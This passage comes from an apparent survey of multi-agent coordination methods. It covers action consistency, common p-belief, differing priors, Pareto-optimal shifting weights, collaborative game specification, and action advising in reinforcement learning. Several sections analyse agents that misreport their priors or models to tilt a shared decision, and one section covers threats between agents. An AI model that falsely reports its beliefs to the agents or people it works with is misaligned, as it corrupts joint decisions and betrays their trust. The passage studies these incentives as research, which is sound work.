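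In this case, the mistake loses only about 0.08 per mission. Both robots read "blocked" in 11% of missions, and the corridor is then worth 3.3 on average, compared with 4 for the detour. The loss would be larger if a blocked corridor were more dangerous or if each robot had collected many weak warnings.

Shimron and Indelman's method, published in December 2025, has each agent estimate which joint action the pooled evidence would favour:

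- The agent combines its own observations with everything its partner might have observed. For each combination, it finds the best joint action, and it adds up the probabilities in favour of each action. If the highest total is above 1 − ε, it selects that action. Otherwise, it triggers communication.
- It repeats the calculation from its partner's side to find the probability that the partner will select the same action.
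- It estimates how much its partner's missing observations could change the value of the selected action. If the expected change is large, the agents share data even though they may already agree on what to do. This helps in tasks such as searching, where the reward depends on what the agents end up knowing. (The formal definition has the agents share when the change is small, but in the experiments they share when it is large.)

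In the corridor with a 5% prior, a robot that reads "clear" is certain that the corridor is right, because even a "blocked" reading from its partner would only bring the chance of a blockage back to 5%. A robot that reads "blocked" calculates a 66% chance that the pooled evidence favours the corridor and a 34% chance that it favours the detour. If ε is 0.3, this robot triggers communication. After exchanging readings, the robots take the detour if both have read "blocked". If ε is 0.4, the robot that reads "blocked" stays silent and the team makes the same mistake as before.

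With the lower ε, the robots would exchange readings in 53% of missions to correct a mistake that they make in 11%. Their average payoff would rise from 8.5 to just under 8.6, so each exchange would be worth making only if it reduced the payoff by less than about 0.14 points. The threshold ignores this tradeoff because it depends on how likely the chosen action is to be wrong, but not on how much the team would lose.

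The agents calculate the chance that they will choose the same action and that it will be the right one by multiplying the two probabilities. The result may be inaccurate because both probabilities depend on what the partner has observed. The method also needs more computation than VERIFYAC, since each agent has to consider every pair of observation histories. If each agent has 32 possible histories, there are 1,024 pairs.

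Shimron and Indelman tested the method on simulated fire detection, again with sensors that were right 75% of the time. In a small case, like the example of the two agents who recheck each other's cells, R-VERIFYAC sent both agents back to a cell that each had read as "empty". The new method correctly sent them to a more uncertain cell.

On a larger grid, over 75 runs, both methods communicated at about 12.5% of opportunities and chose different joint actions about a quarter of the time. Judged on the pooled evidence, the new method scored −7.45, R-VERIFYAC −7.55 and full sharing −7.44, where scores closer to zero are better. Agents that shared nothing scored −7.57, so there was little to gain from sharing in this task, and scores varied by about 0.4 or 0.5 from run to run. The results fit the theory but don't show that the method makes much difference in practice.

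In *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2026) approximate the pooled evidence by having agents exchange proposed joint actions. Each agent then rules out any belief that would have led its partner to propose a different action.

### When messages may be lost

All these methods assume that every message arrives. In the rescue simulation, Kundu and colleagues also blocked communication during 30 of the 200 steps, without warning the robots. Robots that normally shared everything chose different joint actions in 21 steps on average. Robots using ENFORCEAC did so in 16, but the results varied too much between runs to show a clear advantage.

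If both robots can tell that the connection has failed, they can fall back on a plan based only on the evidence they share. The decision is harder when the sender cannot tell whether a message was lost. In the coordinated attack problem, one general sends a messenger to propose an attack at dawn. She won't attack unless she knows the messenger arrived, so the second general sends him back with a confirmation. The second general now needs to know whether the confirmation arrived, so he waits for a confirmation of his own.

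No number of confirmations is enough. Suppose there were safe plans in which the generals attacked after exchanging messages, and take the one that needs the fewest. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrives. The other general must therefore attack even if it doesn't arrive, because otherwise the sender might attack alone. But then the plan would work without the last message, so it didn't need as many messages as we assumed. The same reasoning applies to every earlier message, so the only safe plans are those in which the generals attack without communicating or never attack.

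The proof applies to generals who will not risk attacking alone. The players in Rubinstein's *electronic mail game* (1989) will take a risk if it is worthwhile. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) studies a version of this game with a butcher and a baker. Each can work alone and earn 1, or try to make hot dogs with the other. If both try, they earn 1.1 each on a good day and 0.4 each on a bad day. Someone who tries without the other earns nothing. Trying is therefore worthwhile only on a good day, and only if the other is at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, likely to try too.

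In Rubinstein's game, only one player knows what kind of day it is. On a good day, that player's computer emails the other's, and the two computers automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. If the chance of losing a message is 1%, dozens may arrive before one is lost, and both players will know that it is a good day. Yet Rubinstein showed that rational players would still work alone, however many messages arrived.

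A player who receives nothing will work alone, because it is probably a bad day. If the player who sent the first email gets no reply, either the email or the reply was lost. The email is slightly more likely to have been lost, because a reply could be lost only if the email had arrived. The sender therefore sees a chance of just over 50% that the other player received nothing and will work alone. That risk is far too high, so the sender works alone too. The same reasoning then applies to a player who has received one message and is waiting for the next, and to every later message.

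The players would do better with fewer messages. Suppose the first player can send only one email and the other cannot reply. On a good day, the sender knows that the email has a 99% chance of arriving, so trying to make hot dogs is worth 1.089 on average, more than working alone. A receiver who gets the email knows that the sender will try, so it makes sense for the receiver to try too. They succeed on 99% of good days. With automatic replies, they never succeed, because a sender who gets no reply has a reason to doubt that the email arrived.

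In 1989, Monderer and Samet described the weaker kind of common knowledge that makes this possible. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on. When a single email arrives, the players have common 99% belief that the day is good, which is more than they need. Robots with a fairly reliable connection could use the same approach when a mismatch would be harmful but not disastrous, but they would have to agree in advance that one message is enough to act on.

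People seem to be sensitive to how much they know about each other's knowledge. In 2014 experiments by Thomas and co-authors, participants acting as merchants were most willing to make hot dogs when a loudspeaker had announced the price to everyone, and least willing when they did not know whether the other merchant knew it. In two intermediate conditions, a messenger had told both merchants the price, but some doubt remained about what one knew of the other's knowledge. Participants were about equally willing in both, although the doubt arose at different levels. Krafft and colleagues found that common p-belief predicted this pattern better than three other models, because it depends only on the weakest level of belief. They had little data and did not test the models on new participants, so they call the result suggestive.

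### Acting at different times

*Joint Behavior and Common Belief* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2023) argues that agents can sometimes act jointly without common belief, contrary to what earlier researchers thought. In its example, two generals act against an enemy camp at different times. General Y is too weak to defeat the enemy and has to move on. She knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day, so she sets traps behind the enemy and leaves a soldier to tell him. At 11:30, she receives a false report that Z has been captured. Z arrives at noon, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

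The generals defeated the enemy together, but they never had common belief in the plan. Before noon, Z did not know there was an enemy, and from 11:30, Y believed Z would never come. They succeeded because Y believed in the plan when she set the traps and Z believed in it when he attacked.

Friedenberg and Halpern's *action-stamped common belief* requires each agent to believe, whenever it is carrying out part of the plan, that everyone will do their part at the right time. Each agent must also believe that the others will believe this when they act, and so on. The agents' beliefs at other times don't matter. The definition also covers groups whose members change, such as firefighters who arrive at a burning building one after another.

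Action-stamped common belief is provably both necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour in which agents act only if they believe that everyone else will do their part. Two burglars who happen to rob the same bank and unknowingly disable different alarms do not act this way, although each succeeds only because of the other. The theorem is useful mainly because it makes it unnecessary in practice to establish endless levels of belief. If every agent believes in the plan whenever it acts, the higher levels follow.

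A robot that requires common belief in a plan before acting might refuse to help when it could. Suppose a building has collapsed, and rescuers can either wait a week for a heavy machine or go in at once to support the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. They go in, expecting the robot within three hours, but it takes eight. The robot can't rule out that they have stopped expecting it, so there is no common belief in the plan. Under the stricter requirement, it would refuse to start, and everyone inside would have to wait for the machine. Under the weaker condition, it only has to believe that the rescuers expected it when they supported the roof.

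The weaker condition does not solve the coordinated attack problem. Friedenberg and Halpern note that agents who must act at the same time still need ordinary common belief. Even agents who act in turn need a reliable way to pass on the message. If Y had thought her soldier might not reach Z, she could not have been sure that Z would attack.

The corridor robots could use this by going one at a time. The first robot chooses a route and leaves a marker at the fork, and the second follows it, so they never split up and don't need a radio. But the first robot has to choose before it can learn the second's reading. With a 10% prior, it takes the corridor after a "clear" reading and the detour after a "blocked" one, and the team earns about 7.06 on average. This is hardly more than the 7 the team would earn by ignoring both sensors, and well below the 7.7 it could earn by pooling their readings.

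## When agents start from different assumptions

The corridor robots reach the same belief by pooling their readings only because both start from a 10% prior. Suppose robot A starts from 5% and robot B from 30%, perhaps because A's designers studied new buildings and B's studied old ones. Both treat the sensors as 70% reliable and share every reading. If one sensor reads "clear" and the other "blocked", the readings cancel out, so A returns to 5% and takes the corridor, while B returns to 30% and takes the detour. The sensors differ 42% of the time, so these robots split up as often as the original pair did when they didn't share readings.

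More shared readings lead the robots to the same route only if they favor one answer strongly enough. Each reading multiplies both robots' odds of a blockage by the same likelihood ratio, so B's odds stay about eight times A's. If "clear" readings outnumber "blocked" ones, both robots' estimates fall below the 20% threshold and both take the corridor. If "blocked" readings outnumber "clear" ones by two or more, both take the detour. If the counts are equal or there is one more "blocked" reading, the robots still disagree.

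When agents have different models of how the evidence arises, even unlimited data may not resolve their disagreement. Clifton's *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* illustrates this problem with an example that Rohin Shah summarises in the *Alignment Newsletter*. Two players repeatedly play the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a split of $10 and neither player gets anything if the responder refuses. This responder always refuses less than $4. It may be building a reputation to get better offers later, or it may have committed itself to refusing low offers. Both explanations fit its behaviour, however many games they play. But in a one-off game, where a reputation is worthless, only a committed responder would refuse $1.

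### Should rational agents share a prior?

Economists have long disagreed about whether rational agents can start from different assumptions. John Harsanyi used a common prior in his theory of games with private information in the 1960s, and Aumann defended the assumption in 1987, arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for holding different probabilities. On this view, if A gives a claim a 5% probability and B gives it 30%, they have different information or at least one of them has made a mistake.

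Stephen Morris challenged the assumption that agents start with the same prior in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995). Bayesian decision theory requires one person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't require two people to have the same probabilities, just as it doesn't require them to have the same tastes. Learning from experience may bring people's beliefs together, but only on questions where they have enough experience in common. Morris also points out that economists already work with theories that let tastes differ, in response to some economists' worry that a theory could explain anything if it let priors differ freely.

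Robin Hanson's *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) examines what agents believe about where their priors came from. Suppose a factory tosses a coin, unrelated to the corridor, to decide which robot gets the 5% prior and which gets the 30% prior. A robot that knows this has no reason to prefer its own prior, since it would have had its partner's if the coin had landed the other way. Hanson shows that an agent whose prior is consistent with its beliefs about the prior's origin must think that its prior would have been different only if the chances of the event had been different too. Such agents must therefore have the same priors if they agree closely enough about where those priors came from.

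The robots can also discuss where their priors came from. If A's prior comes from records of new buildings and B's from records of old ones, they can ask which kind of building they are in. Designers can often document the origin of a machine's prior, which is harder to do for a person's. But if the prior is implicit in a neural network, its owner may be unable to describe where it came from, and robots at a fork may have no time to investigate. Nayebi's protocol doesn't need a common prior, but it can take far too many messages.

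### A bargain that rewards good predictions

Agents may be able to agree on a plan even if they can't agree on what to believe. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) and *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) study two people, called principals, who build one robot to act for both. The principals want a *Pareto-optimal* plan, one that can't be improved for one of them without making it worse for the other. If they share a prior, a theorem of Harsanyi's implies that the robot should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, with weights that never change.

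Critch and Russell show that fixed weights can fail when the principals have different priors. In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, and their robot will decide who gets it. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, which is in effect a bet on the colour. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red and Bob is 90% sure it is green, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this plan to splitting.

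A robot with fixed weights can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the whole cake is worth 30r, giving it to Bob is worth 30(1 − r) and splitting it is worth 20. None of these values depends on the colour, so the robot always gives the cake to Alice if r is above 2/3, always gives it to Bob if r is below 1/3 and always splits it if r is in between. When r is exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them. But one of them is always the split, so either Alice or Bob never gets more than half the cake and can't expect 27.

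The weights therefore have to change with what the robot sees. At each step, a Pareto-optimal robot chooses the action a that maximises

w₁P₁(o) · E₁[U₁ | o, a] + w₂P₂(o) · E₂[U₂ | o, a].

Here w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and o is everything the robot has observed so far. P₁(o) is the probability of those observations under the first principal's model, given the robot's past actions. E₁[U₁ | o, a] is the utility the first principal would now expect from action a. The robot judges each principal's interests by that principal's own beliefs, and gives more weight to the one who predicted the observations better.

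Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake turns out to be red. Alice gave this a probability of 90% and Bob gave it 10%:

- Alice's new weight is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.
- Bob's new weight is (0.5 × 0.1) / 0.50 = 0.1.

Giving Alice the cake is now worth 27, splitting it 20 and giving it to Bob 3, so Alice gets the cake. If Alice had given red a probability of 60% and Bob 40%, the new weights would be 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the cake would then be worth only 18, while splitting it would still be worth 20, so the robot would split it. Both would also have preferred splitting in advance, because each would have valued the bet at only 18.

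If the robot can choose between plans at random, a plan is Pareto-optimal exactly when it maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], as calculated in advance, for some pair of weights. Imagine a world in which a weighted coin decides at the start whether Alice's model is true and only her utility counts, or Bob's model is true and only his counts. The robot never sees the coin. A plan's average payoff in this world is the same weighted sum, so the best plan there is also Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob. As the robot makes observations, it would update its probabilities for how the coin landed. Those probabilities are the weights in the formula, which is why the calculation looks like Bayes' rule.

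### When both agents want the same thing

If both principals have the same utility U, the formula becomes simpler. The best action is then the one with the highest expected utility under the averaged prior w₁P₁ + w₂P₂, updated by Bayes' rule. The corridor robots can use this method if they start with equal weights and share every reading. Suppose they have shared a single "blocked" reading so far:

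| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of a blockage | 5% | 30% |
| Probability it gave to a "blocked" reading | 32% | 42% |
| Weight after the reading | 43% | 57% |
| Own estimate after the reading | 10.9% | 50% |

The weighted average of the two new estimates is 33.1%, the same result as averaging the priors first, to get 17.5%, and then updating on the reading. With equal weights, the average of the new estimates would be 30.5%, because equal weights don't account for B's better prediction.

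When the two sensors differ, the averaged probability of a blockage returns to 17.5%. The corridor is worth 4.75 and the detour 4, so both robots take the corridor. B still puts the chance of a blockage at 30% and thinks the corridor is worth only 1. But once B expects A to take the corridor, it does better by going there too than by splitting up and getting −10. The agreement therefore holds in this case without outside enforcement.

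The robots now have action consistency, but their pooled evidence no longer determines which action is right. When the readings are evenly balanced, the corridor is the better choice under A's prior and the detour is better under B's. Shimron and Indelman could define an optimal joint action because they gave all agents the same prior.

Averaging would be wrong if the priors reflected evidence that only one robot had. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know each other's beliefs and have already learned whatever they can from them. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, Critch suggests that she might trade some of her weight for that information, but he leaves the terms to future work.

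Different priors can also give agents with the same goal a reason to deceive each other. If B claims a prior of 50% when its real prior is 30%, the average rises to 27.5% and the team takes the detour whenever the readings differ. In those cases, B thinks the detour is worth 3 more than the corridor. The lie changes nothing when the readings match, so B expects it to improve the team's result by 1.26 on average, while A would expect it to do harm.

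A reviewer for the machine-learning conference NIPS (2018) thought that the shifting weights would remove the incentive to cheat, because a principal with a false model would predict badly and lose influence. That penalty works only if there are enough observations before the important decision. Critch lists false reports of beliefs and goals as an unsolved problem.

### Can both sides expect to win?

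Alice and Bob each accept the bet because they expect to be right. The amounts they expect add up to 54, but the robot gives the whole cake to one of them, so they will get 30 in total. Splitting it would have given them 40. If red and green are in fact equally likely, each gets 15 on average, instead of the 20 they would get from splitting.

The philosopher Philippe Mongin called such agreement "spurious unanimity", because the two sides want the same plan for incompatible reasons. In 2014, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler proposed a stricter test that also requires a single belief under which everyone involved would prefer the deal. The cake bet fails this test because Alice gains only if the chance of red is above 2/3, and Bob gains only if it is below 1/3.

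Critch defends the bet by arguing that the principals will use their own beliefs to decide whether to cooperate. If a shared robot looks worse to them than separate ones, they may build separate robots that compete. The bet makes sharing more attractive to both, and neither can object that the robot ignored their beliefs. This is a reason to think the bet will persuade people to cooperate, but not that it will leave them better off.

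Bob also has a reason to back out once he has seen a red cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the principals must stay willing to honour the contract after the robot has settled its implicit bets. For an expensive system that both can switch off, that would take a binding commitment. Backing out is less of a risk among agents with a shared goal, because they all get the same reward and none gains at another's expense. B may still think that the team has taken the wrong route, but it has not lost out to a partner.

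The theorem doesn't determine the starting weights either. A plan that gives all the weight to Alice is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would probably reject it. Each side will compare the plan with what it could get on its own, and Critch leaves this part of the bargaining open. Another NIPS reviewer doubted that people would insist on Pareto-optimality, since they often prefer a fairer outcome. The reviewer added that people may be unwilling or unable to state their beliefs precisely.

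*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the method on a small grid. Each principal wanted the robot to reach a different cell. One believed the robot's moves always worked as intended, and the other believed they were partly random. According to one review, the robot came to favour the principal whose model better explained what happened. The simulation confirms that the mathematics works as described, but it doesn't show whether real principals would accept the result.

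### Agreeing on a model before bargaining

In Critch and Russell's model, the principals meet before they build their robot, but agents from separate developers may first meet after deployment, with different priors and no agreement about what to do. Many bargaining methods require a common prior, and nothing ensures that separately built agents will have one. Clifton calls this the *prior selection problem*.

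The consequences can be serious when the agents have different goals. Suppose one agent threatens another, which would lose 10 by giving in and 50 if the threat were carried out. The target gives in only if it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above 20%. The threatener assumes that the target puts this chance at 30%, so it commits to the threat. The target actually puts it at 10% and refuses, and the threat is carried out, which harms both agents. If they had used the same probability, and both had known it, the threatener would have known whether the target would give in, and would not have made a threat that would fail.

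Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes that such agents first agree on a description of their situation and then bargain within it. The method has five steps:

1. Each agent forms a private model of the situation, including the available actions and what each outcome is worth to each agent. If an agent is a neural network without an explicit model, its developers may be able to extract one that fits its behaviour.
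2. Each agent reports its model to the other, truthfully or not.
3. Each checks whether the other's report is close enough to its own. If not, it refuses to continue and acts as it would have done by default.
4. If both accept, they combine the reports into a common model, for instance by averaging the payoffs.
5. They apply a rule that they have both accepted, such as choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, and carry out the result. (An *equilibrium* is a set of actions from which no agent gains by departing alone.)

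Clifton illustrates this with a noisy version of the game of Chicken. It resembles two vehicles meeting at a one-lane bridge, where each wants to go first and the worst outcome is for both to go. The total payoff is highest if the vehicle with more to gain goes first. Each agent estimates the difference between their gains with some random error, and by default acts on its own estimate. A quarter of the time, each agent estimates that it has more to gain, so both go and they crash. In another quarter of cases, each estimates that the other has more to gain, so both wait.

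Suppose the first vehicle estimates its own advantage at +0.3 and the second estimates that same advantage at −0.2. By default, both would go. If they report these numbers and average them, they get +0.05, so the first goes and the second waits, without having to find out whose estimate was better.

But the second vehicle could have falsely reported −0.6. The average would then have been −0.15, and the second vehicle would have gone first. The refusal in step 3 is meant to discourage such lies. If the reports can differ by at most 0.7, the honest reports would be accepted because they differ by only 0.5, but the false report would raise the difference to 0.9 and trigger a refusal. The vehicles would then fall back on their defaults and crash, which gives the second vehicle a good reason not to lie.

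A strict limit also punishes honest agents. If each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, two honest agents' estimates would differ by more than 0.7 about a third of the time. Clifton points out that agents that have to keep each other honest this way will sometimes fail to agree on a model, even when both follow the best available strategy.

In his simulation, Clifton set σ, the scale of the errors, to 0.5 and had agents refuse when their reports differed by 8σ or more, which is a difference of 4. He says that he chose this limit by trial and error. He then treated the developers' choice of how much their agents should distort their reports as a game of its own, ran 1,000 repetitions and found a single equilibrium. The distortions he allowed were no larger than σ. If σ is the standard deviation of normal errors, even two agents that both lied as much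 as possible would exceed the limit less than once in 10,000 encounters. The example therefore shows how the method fits together, but it is a weak test of whether refusal deters lying. (If two accepted reports contain equal and opposite distortions, the lies cancel out in the average.)

Agents can honestly agree on a common model that is wrong. Clifton describes agents that underestimate the risk of falsely detecting a nuclear launch and put their weapons on a sensitive trigger. Conflict can also be an equilibrium of a model that both sides accept. Training agents to build explicit models and maximise utility within them might also encourage them to do so when it is dangerous.

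The agents may also agree on every fact and still disagree about what is fair. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) concerns bargaining problems in which agents prefer different Pareto-optimal outcomes. At the bridge, the vehicles need to agree on a rule for who goes first as well as on the payoffs. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study a way to limit the damage from such disagreements in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), in which agents change how they play so that everyone is sure to do at least as well as by default. For example, two vehicles might agree to stop whenever both would otherwise have driven onto the bridge.

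### What each method needs

| Requirement | Shifting weights | Collaborative game specification |
|---|---|---|
| Shared record of observations | Essential, because the weights depend on how well each model predicted it | Not essential, because each agent can form its model from its own data |
| Binding commitment | Needed when goals differ, because the loser of a bet has a reason to leave | Needed if an agent could gain by ignoring the agreed model after hearing the other's report |
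| Readable models | Each model must give probabilities for the observations | The agents must be able to state their models in a common form, and preferably check each other's |

Keeping one record of observations is harder for a team than for Critch and Russell's single robot, which makes every observation itself. If the two corridor robots apply the formula to different records, they will calculate different weights and may split up again. They must first pool their readings, or at least agree on which ones to use.

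If the agents have a shared record, they can also use it to limit false reports in collaborative game specification. They could agree in advance to give more weight to whichever reported model fits the shared data better, instead of taking a simple average. An agent that distorted its model would then risk losing influence over the result if the distortion made the model fit the data worse.

In the ultimatum game, both explanations of the responder's behaviour predicted every refusal equally well, so the record doesn't change the agents' starting weights. Averaging the two models is still useful. Suppose two agents that share their winnings have to make one offer in a single game, and they give each explanation a weight of one half. Offering $1 leaves them $9 if the responder was building a reputation and nothing if it was committed, or $4.50 on average. Offering $4 leaves them $6 either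 way, so they should offer $4. Offering $1 would be better only if they started with a weight of more than two thirds on the reputation model.

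## Passing on learned skills and experience

A sensor reading shared between the corridor robots applies to one occasion, since the blockage may be gone by the next mission. An agent can also pass on what it has learned over many missions, such as which route usually earns the most reward. This changes the receiver's policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its *Q-values* (its estimates of the total reward that will follow each action in each situation), so it affects every later decision the receiver makes at that fork. A wrong Q-value can spoil every trip until the receiver unlearns it, whereas a wrong reading may spoil only one.

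Agents can also learn from each other's ordinary observations. In the telephone network that Dutta and colleagues simulated, agents waited until they had finished connecting a call, then told the others involved how much bandwidth they had left. The receivers used these reports to update their learned estimates for future calls. This raised the share of calls connected by up to 60% compared with the benchmark methods, while using as little as a quarter as many messages.

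### Advice on a budget

In *action advising*, one agent suggests a move, and the learner makes it and learns from the result as if it had chosen the move itself. The agents need a common set of actions, but they can differ in how they learn and in how they represent the world. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied advisers that had already mastered a task and could give advice only a fixed number of times. They compared four ways of spending the budget:

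- **Early advising.** The adviser suggests a move in every situation until the budget runs out.
- **Importance advising.** The adviser speaks only when the choice matters, which it measures by the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values in that situation.
- **Mistake correcting.** The learner announces its intended move, and the adviser speaks only if the choice matters and it disagrees.
- **Predictive advising.** The adviser does the same, but guesses the learner's intended move from its past behaviour.

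In Pac-Man, the adviser could give at most 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the number of moves in one well-played game. When adviser and learner were alike, importance advising did slightly better than early advising, and saving advice for mistakes did better still.

Torrey and Taylor expected more trouble when the adviser and learner represented the game differently. One kind of agent used 16 simple counts of nearby objects and levelled off at about 2,600 points a game. Another used seven measures that were designed more carefully and reached about 3,800. No adviser made a learner worse. The weaker kind could even speed up the stronger kind's learning if it advised only on actual or predicted mistakes, and the learner went on to outscore its adviser.

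The learner always follows advice in this set-up, so the adviser's choice of action overrides the learner's own for as long as the advice lasts. But the learner still updates its Q-values from its own rewards, so once the advice budget runs out, it can learn to choose better actions than the adviser recommended.

### Advisers that are still learning

In a team that learns together, nobody has mastered the task. da Silva, Glatt and Costa (2017), in *Simultaneously Learning and Advising in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, let any agent ask for advice and any teammate answer, depending on how confident each is. An agent that has been in a situation n times asks with probability

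P(ask) = (1 + v)^(−√n),

and a teammate that has been in it m times answers with probability

P(answer) = 1 − (1 + v)^(−log₂ m).

With v at 0.5, the value used in the experiments, an agent always asks the first time it meets a situation, 30% of the time after nine visits, and 2% of the time after 100. A teammate that has seen the situation only once never answers, and one that has seen it 16 times answers 80% of the time. A second version replaces log₂ m with √m times the gap between the teammate's highest and lowest Q-values, and uses a larger v. Each agent has separate budgets for asking and answering. A learner that gets several answers follows the majority.

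Da Silva and colleagues tested this on three simulated footballers learning to score against an expert goalkeeper. From practice episode 1,400 until training ended at episode 5,000, the team using the second version scored significantly more often than a team without advice. The agents used less than 40% of their advice budget.

Importance advising did harm in the same test. Between roughly episodes 100 and 750, its team scored less often than the team without advice. Early in training, the gaps between an agent's Q-values depend largely on which actions it happened to try first, so these advisers gave advice about situations they had not yet learned to handle. When the advisers could also see the learner's intended action, their budget lasted longer, they gave more misleading advice, and the team was still worse off at the end of training.

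### An adviser from another building

Visit counts measure how much experience an adviser has, but not whether that experience applies to the learner's situation. Suppose a robot crosses a building alone, with the usual payoffs of 10 for a clear corridor, −20 for a blocked one and 4 for the detour. Its adviser has reached the fork 256 times in another building with the same layout, where the corridor was blocked 5% of the time. The corridor is worth 8.5 on average there, so the adviser is right to prefer it. In the robot's building, the corridor is blocked half the time and is worth −5 on average, so the detour is better.

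After four visits to the fork, the learner has a 44% chance of asking for advice. The adviser has a 96% chance of answering, and it recommends the corridor, where the learner scores 9 points lower on average than on the detour. Under the second version of the formula, the adviser is almost certain to answer, because the gap between its Q-values is large. Asking more advisers from the same building would not help, because they would win the majority vote with advice based on the same irrelevant experience.

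The damage is limited because the learner collects its own rewards, so every blocked trip lowers its estimate for the corridor. It also asks for advice less often as its visits increase. It would ask about 13 times at this fork, and following the advice would earn it roughly 110 fewer points than taking the detour each time.

The method doesn't check whether earlier advice turned out well, and da Silva and colleagues leave ways of judging advisers to future work. As a simple check, the adviser could send the risk it expects along with its suggestion. If the corridor were blocked on only 5% of trips, the learner would meet a blockage on both of its first two trips only one time in 400, so two blockages would be a good reason to stop asking that adviser.

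A learner could also choose its advisers by their past scores. Fachantidis, Taylor and Vlahavas (2017), in *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that an adviser's average score matters, and so does how much its scores vary relative to that average. The adviser in the example would have high and steady scores, but they would all come from the wrong building.

In *Learning by Reusing Previous Advice in Teacher-Student Paradigm* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2020), learners can reuse old advice instead of asking again. This worked better than using each piece of advice once, partly because in noisy environments a learner may need to try an action several times to learn from it. At the fork, however, a learner that reused advice would repeat the mistake even without a new message from the adviser.

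### Learning how to advise

*Learning to Teach in Cooperative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Omidshafiei, Kim et al., 2018) trains agents to give advice instead of having them follow a fixed formula. Each agent has separate policies for performing the task, deciding when to ask for advice and deciding what to advise. The adviser receives the learner's observation and both agents' Q-values for it, so it can see where they disagree. It may then suggest any of the learner's actions, including one it would not choose itself, or stay silent. Training alternates between learning the task and improving the advice.

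The reward for good advice has to be chosen carefully. When the researchers rewarded advisers for the points the team earned, the advisers dictated the best move every time. The team did well with the advice but badly once it stopped, because the learners had not learned the task. In the final version, the adviser and learner both earn a reward when the learner's estimate of its future reward passes a threshold. This ties the reward for advice to the learner's progress, but both agents would also earn it if the learner overestimated its future reward.

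These are the average final results in three small games for two agents. In the hallway and the room, the agents had to reach opposite goals:

| Method | Repeated game | Hallway | Room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 2.75 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Early advising by an expert | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Importance advising by an expert | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Visit-based advising (da Silva and colleagues) | 2.49 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
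| Learned advising | 4.52 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

Advice from experts was sometimes worse than none. Omidshafiei and colleagues attribute this to advisers that give advice too often and suggest only the move they consider best, which leaves the learner no room to explore.

They then changed one agent's controls in the room game, so that the command meaning "up" for one agent meant "left" for the other. The two expert methods that had worked best before now produced no learning, because the advisers kept sending commands that meant something else to the receiver. Learned advising did best under every arrangement of the controls, presumably because its advisers were trained on how much each suggestion helped the learner.

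### Sharing whole experiences

Instead of a recommendation, an agent can send a record of what it saw, what it did, what reward it got and what it saw next. Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht (2020), in *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had every agent train on its teammates' records as well as its own. For each record from teammate k, learner i adds this term to the loss that training reduces:

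−λ × [πᵢ(a | o) / πₖ(a | o)] × log πᵢ(a | o) × [r + γVᵢ(o′) − Vᵢ(o)].

Here o is what the teammate saw, a is what it did, r is the reward and o′ is what it saw next. πᵢ(a | o) is the probability that the learner would have done the same. Vᵢ is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, and γ discounts later rewards. The last bracket is positive if the action turned out better than the learner expected, and training then makes the learner more likely to take it. λ is the overall weight given to teammates' records, which Christianos and colleagues set to 1.

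The fraction is called an *importance weight*. If the teammate takes an action 80% of the time and the learner would take it 20% of the time, the record gets a weight of 0.25. This corrects for the teammate producing four times as many such records as the learner would. When the two disagree, the learner therefore uses its own policy to decide how much the record counts and its own value estimates to decide whether the outcome was good.

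Christianos and colleagues compared this with agents that learned alone and agents that all used one shared policy:

| Task | Learning alone | One shared policy | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey (average reward) | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
| Foraging, three agents (share of food collected) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Smaller warehouse, four robots (deliveries) | 40.1 | 36.8 | 45.1 |
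| Larger warehouse, four robots (deliveries) | 13.8 | 9.5 | 24.0 |

Agents that learn alone tend to improve at different speeds, which can hold the team back. A warehouse robot that learns first may make all the deliveries and leave the others nothing to learn from. Robots that all used one shared policy learned quickly but then levelled off, which Christianos and colleagues attribute to identical robots being unable to develop different behaviour. Agents that shared experience kept separate policies, and most of their importance weights stayed between 0.5 and 1.5, so the agents disagreed only mildly.

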